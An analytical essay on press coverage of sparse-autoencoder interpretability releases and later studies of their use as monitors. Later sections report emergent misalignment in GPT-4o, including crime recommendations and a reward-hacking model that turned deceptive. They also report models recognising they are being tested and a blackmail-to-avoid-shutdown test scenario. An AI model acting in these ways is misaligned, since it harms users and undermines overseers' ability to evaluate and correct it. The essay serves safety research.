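### What readers learned about OpenAI's limitations

The same four pieces follow OpenAI's post closely. They are The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*; Christoph Schwaiger's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*, in Tom's Guide; Hiller's *OpenAI Unveils Breakthrough in GPT-4 Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on Blockchain.News; and Rodriguez's *The Method OpenAI Uses to Extract Interpretable Concepts from GPT-4* (2024), on Towards AI. The table shows which of OpenAI's stated limitations each writer reported.

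| Limitation in OpenAI's post | The Decoder | Tom's Guide | Hiller | Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many features are hard to interpret | Yes | Yes | "Some" features | Yes |
| No good way to check interpretations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The SAE misses some of GPT-4's behaviour | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Performance equivalent to roughly 10x less training compute | No | No | No | "Significantly less compute" |
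| A full map may need billions or trillions of features | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers still don't know how the model computes and uses the features | No | In part | No | Yes |

OpenAI put the compute figure in the middle of a bullet point, between an acknowledgement that the SAE doesn't capture all of the model's behaviour and the estimate of billions or trillions of features. The Decoder and Hiller reported the acknowledgement and the estimate but left out the figure. Rodriguez reported all three points but replaced the number with "significantly less", which could mean half the compute or a thousandth of it. Schwaiger left out the whole bullet point.

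They may have dropped the figure because it is hard to explain to readers who don't know what training compute is or why anyone would run a model on an imperfect copy of its own activations. Leaving it out prevented a likely misunderstanding, that OpenAI had built a worse version of GPT-4. But the figure was the only measurement in OpenAI's list. Without it, a reader who learns that the SAE "doesn't show everything" can't tell how much it misses.

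The Decoder reported Anthropic's comparison with training compute, which was that finding all of a model's features would take many times the computing power used to train the model. It didn't report how much performance GPT-4 lost with OpenAI's partial set of features. The article is also a little inconsistent about the size of a full set. The Decoder estimated that GPT-4 probably uses "millions or even billions" of concepts, then reported OpenAI's view that a full set would take billions or trillions of features.

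Some of the coverage used stronger wording than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote on social media that it was "sharing progress", while Hiller's headline used the word "breakthrough". OpenAI had said that "many" features were hard to interpret, but Hiller wrote "some". Schwaiger wrote that, according to the researchers, the 16 million features reveal what GPT-4 is "thinking" about. OpenAI had written only that they "often appear to correspond to understandable concepts". Schwaiger also wrote that OpenAI's methods scale to GPT-4o, a newer model, although OpenAI had reported results only for GPT-4 and smaller models.

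Schwaiger did better than The Decoder or Hiller on one point, because he told his readers that OpenAI had no good way to check its interpretations. Without such a check, even the features that look clear are in doubt.

Rodriguez wrote the most technical of the four articles. He explained TopK and listed the paper's quality tests, including the splicing test that produced the compute figure. He seems to have followed the paper's text very closely, but he mentions "the presence of inactive patients", presumably a mistake for dead latents.

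### A blogger, a podcast and a forum

Willison reported none of the limitations directly, but he alone among these writers described an odd result from trying OpenAI's viewer himself. The most interesting latent he had found so far, number 5140, seemed to respond to divine approval, advice about telling a doctor what medicines you take, and reports reaching the Admiralty. This example gives a better idea of what "difficult to interpret" means than any of the articles that repeated the phrase, though one latent proves little, especially one he mentioned because it was strange.

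According to a notice he also copied from the viewer, only 65,536 features were available, and the passages came from the Pile, a public collection of text, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. If the notice refers to the 16-million-latent SAE, as the mention of internal data suggests, outsiders could browse only about 0.4% of its latents. They also saw those latents only on text from the Pile, so a latent for something common in OpenAI's data but rare in the Pile could look emptier or odder than it was. The six example latents in the conference version of the paper all have numbers below 65,536, so they may come from this selection after all, and not from a smaller SAE.

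The hosts of *Last Week in AI* discussed the paper at greater length on 9 June. One found it very similar to Anthropic's work and thought the two companies had been working in parallel. The other thought OpenAI was taking "a page out of the Anthropic playbook". Both may be right, since OpenAI's first SAEs came out after Anthropic's 2023 paper on a small model but well before its work on Sonnet.

The second host explained clearly why it is hard to judge an SAE. Researchers train it to reconstruct activations, but they want it to capture meaning, and no obvious number measures that. He also asked how much performance a model loses when it has to rely on the parts researchers can interpret. OpenAI's compute figure measures something close to this, but he didn't cite it.

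He was less accurate about what an SAE does. He compared it to a zip file, as if it compressed neuron activity into a shorter list of numbers. An SAE's list is much longer than the original, with 16 million entries in this case. A listener who pictured a zip file would struggle to see why researchers wanted ever more latents, or why OpenAI thought a full map might take billions.

The hosts also disagreed about what the research meant. The first thought such work was starting to challenge the idea that nobody knows what goes on inside language models. He suggested that developers could make a model harder to jailbreak by setting a feature for drugs to zero while it runs. The second called the technique nascent and doubted that it would scale as fast as the models. The second host's view is easier to defend for this paper, because OpenAI had reported no steering of GPT-4.

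On the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers gave a different picture, a good deal more modest than the "strong assurances" OpenAI hoped for in its announcement. The researcher guessed that it would take a year or two to work out the main problems with SAEs, and perhaps another year to scale them up to capture all of a model's behaviour, but described all such numbers as "very low confidence and basically made up". The researcher also expected that GPT-4 wasn't doing anything dangerous inside, and that most of the value would lie in seeing how current models do what they do and in noticing if later systems worked in a fundamentally different way.

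### Gemma Scope as the third item in a product launch

Most of the early reports on Gemma Scope focused on Gemma 2 2B, the small language model that Google launched on the same day. It was the main news in SiliconANGLE's *Google's lightweight Gemma LLMs get smaller* (2024), TNW's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024) and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's new Gemma 2 model outperforms larger LLMs with fewer parameters*. SiliconANGLE called Gemma 2 2B the most important of "three new models", although one of the three, Gemma Scope, is a set of tools for studying models. It covered Gemma Scope last, in two short paragraphs, one of them a quotation from Google. The Decoder gave Gemma Scope one paragraph. TNW was the most informative of the three, as it explained what sparse autoencoders are and reported that there were over 400 of them, covering every layer of the two smaller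 models.

The order matches Google's post for developers, in which Nanda and colleagues listed Gemma Scope third, after the language model and the safety classifiers, and promised "unparalleled insight" into Google's models. The three outlets seem to have followed that post rather than Google DeepMind's separate post on Gemma Scope. The Decoder also repeated as fact the claim that Gemma Scope gives insight into the models' decision-making, which is more than an SAE can show by itself.

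None of the three mentioned a limitation of Gemma Scope. The contrast with coverage of OpenAI's release is sharpest at The Decoder, which had reported three limitations of OpenAI's work. The most likely reason is that OpenAI listed limitations in its announcement and Google didn't. A reader who compared the two articles could conclude that Gemma Scope had fewer problems, though both companies used much the same technique. Google DeepMind's researchers called that technique immature in their technical report, but the report appeared as a preprint in August, so reporters writing on 31 July may not have seen it.

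#### Two longer explanations

The technology site VentureBeat and The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each published an article devoted to Gemma Scope. Both articles explained how sparse autoencoders work, with mixed results.

VentureBeat correctly reported the 400 autoencoders and 30 million learned features, and explained that researchers could use them to follow features from layer to layer. But it made the same mistake about compression as the podcast host, saying that an SAE represents activations with "a smaller set of features". It also criticized the older ReLU rule for setting every value below a threshold to zero, although JumpReLU does that too.

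VentureBeat made a more consequential error near the end of its article, where it presented a doubt about the method as a benefit. Its list of fields in which the release could help includes fixing jailbreaks, steering models and "red-teaming SAEs". These correspond to open problems in the technical report, where red-teaming SAEs means looking for ways in which they fail.

The Batch's article, *Making LLMs Explainable*, correctly says that an SAE rebuilds the activations from a much larger set of vectors than there are values in the original. It first states that each position in the new list corresponds to a distinct concept, but then says only that this is more likely than for the original values. It also reports that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the latents automatically by looking for what the tokens that activated them had in common. The article wrongly describes the 400 SAEs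 as one for each layer, when the two smaller models have only 68 layers between them. Neither The Batch nor VentureBeat reported any weakness in SAEs.

#### MIT Technology Review, three months later

Only one of the six articles reported a serious problem. Scott J. Mulligan wrote in *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) that steering was "not working that well". The article came out on 14 November, three and a half months after the launch, and quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Josh Batson of Anthropic, and Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom of Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the Gemma Scope demonstration.

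According to the more hopeful summary under the headline, autoencoders could help people create AI that is "more easily controlled". Steering is the most direct way to control a model with an SAE, so a reader who stopped at the summary would have missed the main qualification. Mulligan opened with the worry that people might use AI in a sensitive field such as medicine without knowing about critical flaws in how it works. Finding such a flaw would be useful even if steering couldn't fix it.

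The delay probably helped, because by November people had used the tools for months and could say how well they worked, while a reporter on 31 July had little except Google's description. But Mulligan also quoted four people who were in a position to know about problems that the companies' posts hadn't mentioned, and most of the other writers quoted nobody.

### The coverage of Anthropic

The three pieces on Anthropic use grander language, and so did Anthropic. In *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, written for Time on the day of the announcement, Perrigo (2024) called the research a "breakthrough" towards solving the black-box problem. His article is the only one of the three with interviews, though both were with Anthropic staff: Chris Olah, who led the research, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei compared the method to an X-ray or an MRI scan. Olah thought that real understanding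 might let researchers distinguish safe models from ones that only appear safe, but added that this "would require a lot of progress".

Perrigo took care to report that the millions of features were nowhere near the full number, that finding the rest would take more computing power than training Claude had, and that researchers still had to find out whether they could reliably use the features to make a model safer. He put the cost of finding the remaining features in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which is easier to grasp than a comparison with training compute. A dollar estimate might also have made OpenAI's figure easier to report.

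The other two outlets handled Anthropic's claim to be first differently. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), published on 24 May, quoted it as Anthropic's description. VentureBeat made the claim itself, writing that "for the first time" researchers had glimpsed the inner workings of the AI mind. It also stated as fact that the largest models have billions of features, while Axios quoted the researchers as saying that they had no estimate of the number and that thinking in terms of features might not even be right.

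Axios added its own concerns that researchers might have to catalogue each model's features separately, and that someone with bad intentions could use the same controls to make a model more harmful. VentureBeat reported that the researchers had set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, a detail missing from Anthropic's post.

### Golden Gate Claude as an explanation

Later writers and broadcasters used the bridge experiment to explain the other companies' work. On *Last Week in AI*, a host introduced OpenAI's paper by recalling Anthropic's Golden Gate feature, and Mulligan mentioned Golden Gate Claude in his article on Gemma Scope. The experiment was a convenient reference because a chatbot that calls itself a bridge is funny and takes one sentence to describe, while OpenAI had offered lists of text passages and Google DeepMind a latent for idioms.

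Anthropic's demonstration illustrates Gemma Scope fairly well, because visitors to Neuronpedia could steer Gemma 2 in the same way. It is a less suitable example for OpenAI's release, since it didn't show what the latents in GPT-4 would do. A listener could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had shown the same kind of control over its own model.

### Who was quoted

The next table shows how each piece described the work and whom it quoted. "Company text" means any written material from the company concerned, such as posts or papers.

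| Piece | Description of the work | Quoted |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Wired, 6 June | A "peek inside the guts" of ChatGPT | David Bau, Northeastern University |
| Willison, 6 June | A result similar to Anthropic's | Company text |
| Hiller, 7 June | A "breakthrough" | Nobody |
| *#170*, 9 June | "Pretty exciting" research | Nobody |
| Rodriguez, 13 June | A step forward | Nobody |
| The Decoder | A new way to break down GPT-4's inner workings | Company text |
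| Tom's Guide | A "first step" | Company text |
| **Google DeepMind** | | |
| SiliconANGLE, 31 July | An attempt at greater transparency | Company text |
| TNW, 31 July | A tool for transparency | Nobody |
| The Decoder | A tool for transparency | Nobody |
| VentureBeat | Tools that shed light on decision-making | Company text |
| *Making LLMs Explainable* | A system for examining every layer | Nobody |
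| MIT Technology Review, 14 November | A new way to look inside an AI's "mind" | Nanda, Batson, Lin and Bloom |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Time, 21 May | A "breakthrough" | Olah and Amodei, both of Anthropic |
| Axios, 24 May | A map of parts of the model's "mind" | Company text |
| VentureBeat | A first glimpse into the AI mind | Company text |

Only Wired and MIT Technology Review quoted anyone from outside the company whose work they were describing. Of these outsiders, only Bau had no obvious connection to the releases. Batson's employer had made one of the three releases, and Lin and Bloom worked for the site that hosted Google DeepMind's demonstration. These connections are no reason to dismiss what they said, and people with a stake in SAEs are, if anything, more believable when they report that steering works poorly.

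None of the three pieces on Anthropic mentions Stephen Casper, although he published his objections to the company's paper on the day it came out, three days before the Axios article.

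## Whether the hoped-for uses were borne out

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both later tested uses of the kind they had hoped for in 2024. Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests and found that a method requiring much less compute worked better than SAEs. OpenAI looked for the cause of a strange kind of misbehaviour in GPT-4o and found latents it could adjust to increase or reduce that behaviour. These results are compatible because Google DeepMind needed an accurate detector, while OpenAI wanted to explain something it had already observed.

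### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs as monitors. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as catching deception, they should already enable something that had been hard to do. So they compared SAEs with a strong existing method on a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

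They chose to detect prompts in which the user wants something harmful, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak. The existing method was a linear probe, which gives each prompt the score

$$w \cdot x + b$$

where x is the model's activations, and training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. The SAE version adds up the activities of latents instead, and uses only a small set S of them:

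$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i\,f_i(x) + c$$

With few latents in S, a person can see what the detector responds to. The team also expected such a detector to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. A detector built from a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this.

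Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a harmful request but just asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

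| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though sometimes close after extra SAE training |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the first row | About 0.048 below the first row |

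The last row is the most informative because that probe could use everything in the reconstruction and still did worse, so the SAE must have lost or distorted information useful to the probe. The loss hardly mattered on familiar prompts, but on new ones the probe would rank about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations. A monitor has to work on new prompts because people keep inventing jailbreaks.

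Smith and colleagues are less clear about how badly the 20-latent detector did. They call its performance on new prompts "distinctly worse" in their summary, but in the detailed results they write that five or more latents largely closed the gap.

The team also checked whether its own SAEs were causing the problem. It had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations. Training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

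The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the linear probe also benefited from data that SAEs had helped clean. While inspecting the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could score well just by detecting questions. The researchers removed such differences before training the final detectors. Finding these flaws in the data was the only use of SAEs in the project that they found clearly helpful.

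They offered several explanations for the failure. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the concepts may be simple, but the SAE learned them poorly or missed some. The SAE may also have had latents for both real and misleading patterns, with nothing to make a detector rely on the real ones. Better training might fix the second problem but not the first, and the test couldn't distinguish between the two.

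### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental research on SAEs lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They said this experiment alone would not have made them change course. Other researchers had reported poor results for SAEs on probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something), and most of the successes Smith and colleagues knew of were on rather artificial tasks.

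The probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets, including difficult cases with little data or unreliable labels, where SAEs might be expected to help. The team's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that SAE probes did not consistently beat other methods. Early results often looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers "tried hard to find a strong baseline method". They also found that simpler methods could reveal flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs could, which weakens the one success in Google DeepMind's project.

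This study is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But the two researchers had also helped build Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to want SAEs to succeed.

Smith and colleagues cite some evidence in favor of SAEs, a study in which Anthropic researchers found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. The SAE detectors used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, so they could pick up clues scattered through the text. Google DeepMind's team gained little from this method, perhaps because Gemma 2 gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. The team also suspected that a better kind of probe would remove the advantage.

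### Replies in defence of SAEs

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the test was weaker evidence about SAEs than Google DeepMind thought. Even an SAE that decomposed the activations perfectly might not produce detectors that work better on new prompts. In Marks's view, the experiment instead tested the idea that a detector generalises better if it relies on only a few sensible concepts. That idea turned out to be wrong in this case, but it isn't specific to SAEs.

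Another commenter pointed out that a model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labelled datasets. An SAE that captured the model's concept would score lower on Google DeepMind's test, even though it might be better for predicting what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict if the model will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether SAEs reveal how a model works, though not of whether they can detect harmful requests.

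One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that if usefulness is the argument for SAEs, they should be useful for things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The researcher would have accepted a small gap, but thought the actual gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. This seems right for monitoring, since a company that wants to catch harmful requests should use the linear probe, whatever the reason for its success.

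Marks had in mind other uses, where a probe can't be trained because nobody has examples that separate the unwanted behaviour from everything else. Marks and colleagues had worked with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. They used an SAE-based method to find the latents related to gender and switched them off, without needing labelled data on gender. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words also works well. Marks accepted that this result made success on harder cases less certain, but not that it undermined the reason for trying.

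Toward the end of the exchange, a Google DeepMind researcher described SAEs as a "pretty neat unsupervised technique" for making partial sense of activations, more like a clustering algorithm than a way to discover the directions a model actually uses. Marks agreed, and said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's computation probably did have to change their minds.

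### Explaining misbehaviour in GPT-4o

In 2024, OpenAI had steered only GPT-2 small. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) applied an SAE to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

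Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and worked on the middle layer. For each latent, the researchers compared its average activity in the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{retrained}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most and steered the original model with each one. They then selected the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

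The strongest was latent 10, numbered for its tenth-largest increase. It is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. Several of the other nine are related to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

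These labels suggest an explanation that few people would have guessed from the training data. GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious, while learning to predict text. Training on bad advice can make a malicious character more active, because that character makes bad advice more likely. The character also makes other harmful responses more likely, so the model ends up recommending crimes. When reasoning models were retrained in a similar way, their written reasoning sometimes referred to such a character as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", which supports the explanation without relying on the SAE.

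Wang and colleagues' work is the best evidence so far that an SAE can help explain a large model's behaviour. Their SAE had learned its latents from ordinary pretraining data, so nobody had designed it to find this explanation. The steering worked in both directions and on several retrained models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites other work in which separately trained misaligned models shared nearly the same direction. It also raises the objection that a direction found by examining models that already misbehave may describe the misbehaviour rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues did choose their latents in this way, but the objection is weaker in their case because they could also produce the misbehaviour in the original model.

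The explanation is incomplete. Turning up the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, as turning up one of the sarcasm latents did. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the retrained models. The subtitle of OpenAI's announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), is "A misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment", which is therefore too simple. In a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI found latents that seem to protect against the problem, several of them related to answering questions or giving advice. Turning these up helped correct the retrained models, but turning many of them down did little to make the original model misbehave.

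#### How well it worked as a monitor

The toxic persona latent also gave warning of problems that ordinary tests missed. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples. It began to misbehave when 25% of the health advice examples were bad, or 75% of the computer code examples. In both cases, the latent became substantially more active at only 5%, when the tests still found no misbehaviour. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misbehaviour, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

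The latent gave "early warning" only in a limited sense. The researchers compared separate models trained on different mixtures of data, so the latent did not show that a particular model would soon start to misbehave. The model trained on 5% bad examples passed the tests. The signal was useful because it indicated a problem with the data, and adding more of the same data would have made the model worse.

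Another difference is that Wang and colleagues classified models, whereas Google DeepMind tried to classify users' requests. Wang and colleagues averaged a latent's activity over many prompts to find out whether a model had changed, though a single prompt was enough for most models. A latent that is too unreliable to judge one conversation could work well for this purpose.

The researchers called it a "relatively straightforward" case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it easily and had prompts that revealed it. They also compared models before and after brief training, so most other things had stayed the same. When they ranked latents using only the training data, without the prompts that reveal misbehaviour, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. That is encouraging, but they didn't test whether they could have identified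 the harmful latents from that ranking without knowing what to look for.

#### How useful the steering was

OpenAI had also hoped to steer its frontier models. Wang and colleagues showed that this was possible, but they used steering mainly to test what the latents do. To correct a misaligned model, they used a simpler method that doesn't require an SAE: training the model on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misbehaviour caused by insecure-code training to 0.1% of replies, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

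Wang and colleagues wrote that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions, but their discussion gives no figures. SAEs have done worse in other comparisons of steering methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, mentions that they underperform even simple methods on AxBench, a standard set of tests. Part of the difficulty may be choosing the right latents, since Wang and colleagues had to try a thousand to find ten. In their May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability researchers were still studying how to predict which features will steer a model.

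The study therefore includes the experiments on a frontier model that OpenAI promised in its 2024 announcement, and a credible example of the monitoring it hoped for. It doesn't provide the "strong assurances" about powerful AI that OpenAI hoped for in the long term. To give those assurances, OpenAI would have to find problems nobody had seen and be fairly sure it had found all the serious ones.

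### Research with Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind had left most of the testing of Gemma Scope to others. On 19 December 2025 it announced a successor, Gemma Scope 2, and said the first suite had "enabled research in key areas of safety". It linked to three studies as examples: one on hallucination, one on identifying secret information contained in a model, and one on training safer models.

These studies match the 2024 hopes fairly well, at least by subject. Hallucination was one of the problems Google DeepMind originally named, and a model that keeps a secret is a simple stand-in for one that deceives its users. But the announcement covers all three studies in half a sentence and doesn't explain what the SAEs contributed to any of them. That omission matters after the probing results, because a study can use Gemma Scope and still find that another method works better. The examples show that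 researchers are using the suite, which was its main purpose, but not that it solved the problems they were studying.

The announcement's tone is also surprising after the March report. Smith and colleagues had written that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet", and that it was unclear whether models have a true set of concepts for SAEs to find. Nine months later, Google DeepMind again compared the tools to a microscope and said they let researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about". It suggested studying jailbreaks as one use of the new suite, but didn't mention that linear probes had beaten the first suite's SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

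Google DeepMind illustrated the value of Gemma Scope 2 by describing how a 27-billion-parameter biology model had helped to discover a possible route to treating cancer. It acknowledged that it had not trained Gemma Scope 2 on that model, and said only that the tools "might be able to understand" behaviour of this kind.

Releasing the suite was consistent with the March report. Smith and colleagues had said that SAEs would remain one of their tools, and had singled out the Matryoshka method, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, as a promising improvement. The cost argument for releasing the first suite applied even more strongly to the second, which required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much. But someone who read only the announcement wouldn't know that the company's own specialists had become much less hopeful about SAEs.

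The team had restated its position 16 days earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), which described a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure its progress on practical tasks and use whatever methods worked, including many outside mechanistic interpretability. SAEs could still be useful under this approach, but they would be judged against other methods.

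### Anthropic's newer monitoring tools

Anthropic also uses other methods for some of the monitoring it once hoped to do with features. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the company used a linear probe to assess whether Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, knew it was being tested. The probe indicated that the model knew this between 8% and 17% of the time. A linear probe detects only what researchers have thought to look for and depends on the examples they gave it, a limitation that SAEs were supposed to avoid.

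Another of Anthropic's methods, the natural language autoencoder, keeps the basic design of an SAE but replaces the latents with English. One module turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Anthropic trains the two together to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down, but it refused on ethical grounds. It didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, while the model hardly ever mentioned it.

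This is much closer to the monitoring that Anthropic imagined in 2024 than anything it had shown with Claude 3 Sonnet. It also saves researchers from reading dozens of passages to work out what a latent means. But the training still rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so a description could contain a false statement and still help the second module rebuild the vector. Researchers therefore have to check the descriptions in other ways, as they do with labels for latents.

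### Whether neurons needed decomposing at all

All three companies had built SAEs because they believed that individual neurons were mostly unreadable. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata's earlier work, including at OpenAI, had helped to establish the usual view.

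Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. This makes the explanation more convincing than one that fits only cats and cars.

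Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and branches out into related ones. A neuron in a language model might first respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated.

The essay gives figures for two language models:

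| Model | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | About 70% of 500 random neurons have one main meaning | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons interpreted in 2023 |
| Qwen3-32B | About 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood | None |

A pole appears to be either the positive or the negative direction in which a neuron can be active. The GPT-2 XL figures come from the Hindustan Times. The sample is large enough that chance could shift the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata had better tools in 2026, the 90% is for a different model, and a neuron with "small related offshoots" still counts as having one main job.

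Nanda made a similar objection, saying that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the neurons in the essay still seemed to have more than one meaning. Some people at OpenAI were far more enthusiastic, and one called it potentially "a major moment in scientific history". Specialists were mostly calmer. A post quoted on thezvi lists Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper, among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.

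If Cammarata is right, the case for SAEs is weaker, because researchers could study the units a model already has without training a second network or accounting for what its reconstruction leaves out. But the figures don't show that neurons are easier to interpret than latents. When Anthropic compared random neurons and latents in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, it found the latents easier to interpret. Perhaps the researchers gave up on the neurons too soon, as Cammarata believes people did with the cat-and-car neuron, or Cammarata may be too ready to see a common theme. To settle this, researchers would need to repeat Anthropic's comparison with the tools of 2026, putting equal effort into neurons and latents.

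Neurons are also not a direct replacement for the SAEs that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, because those SAEs worked on the residual stream. The stream has no neurons of its own, and some of what it carries comes from attention. Someone who could interpret every neuron would still have to work out what the stream represents as a whole at a given point, which is what an SAE is meant to describe.

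According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His deliberately absurd example was a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Cammarata expects explanations to become more reliable as researchers understand more of the network, because each explanation has to fit with the others. However, the essay calls the language-model results preliminary and leaves the technical details to a companion paper.
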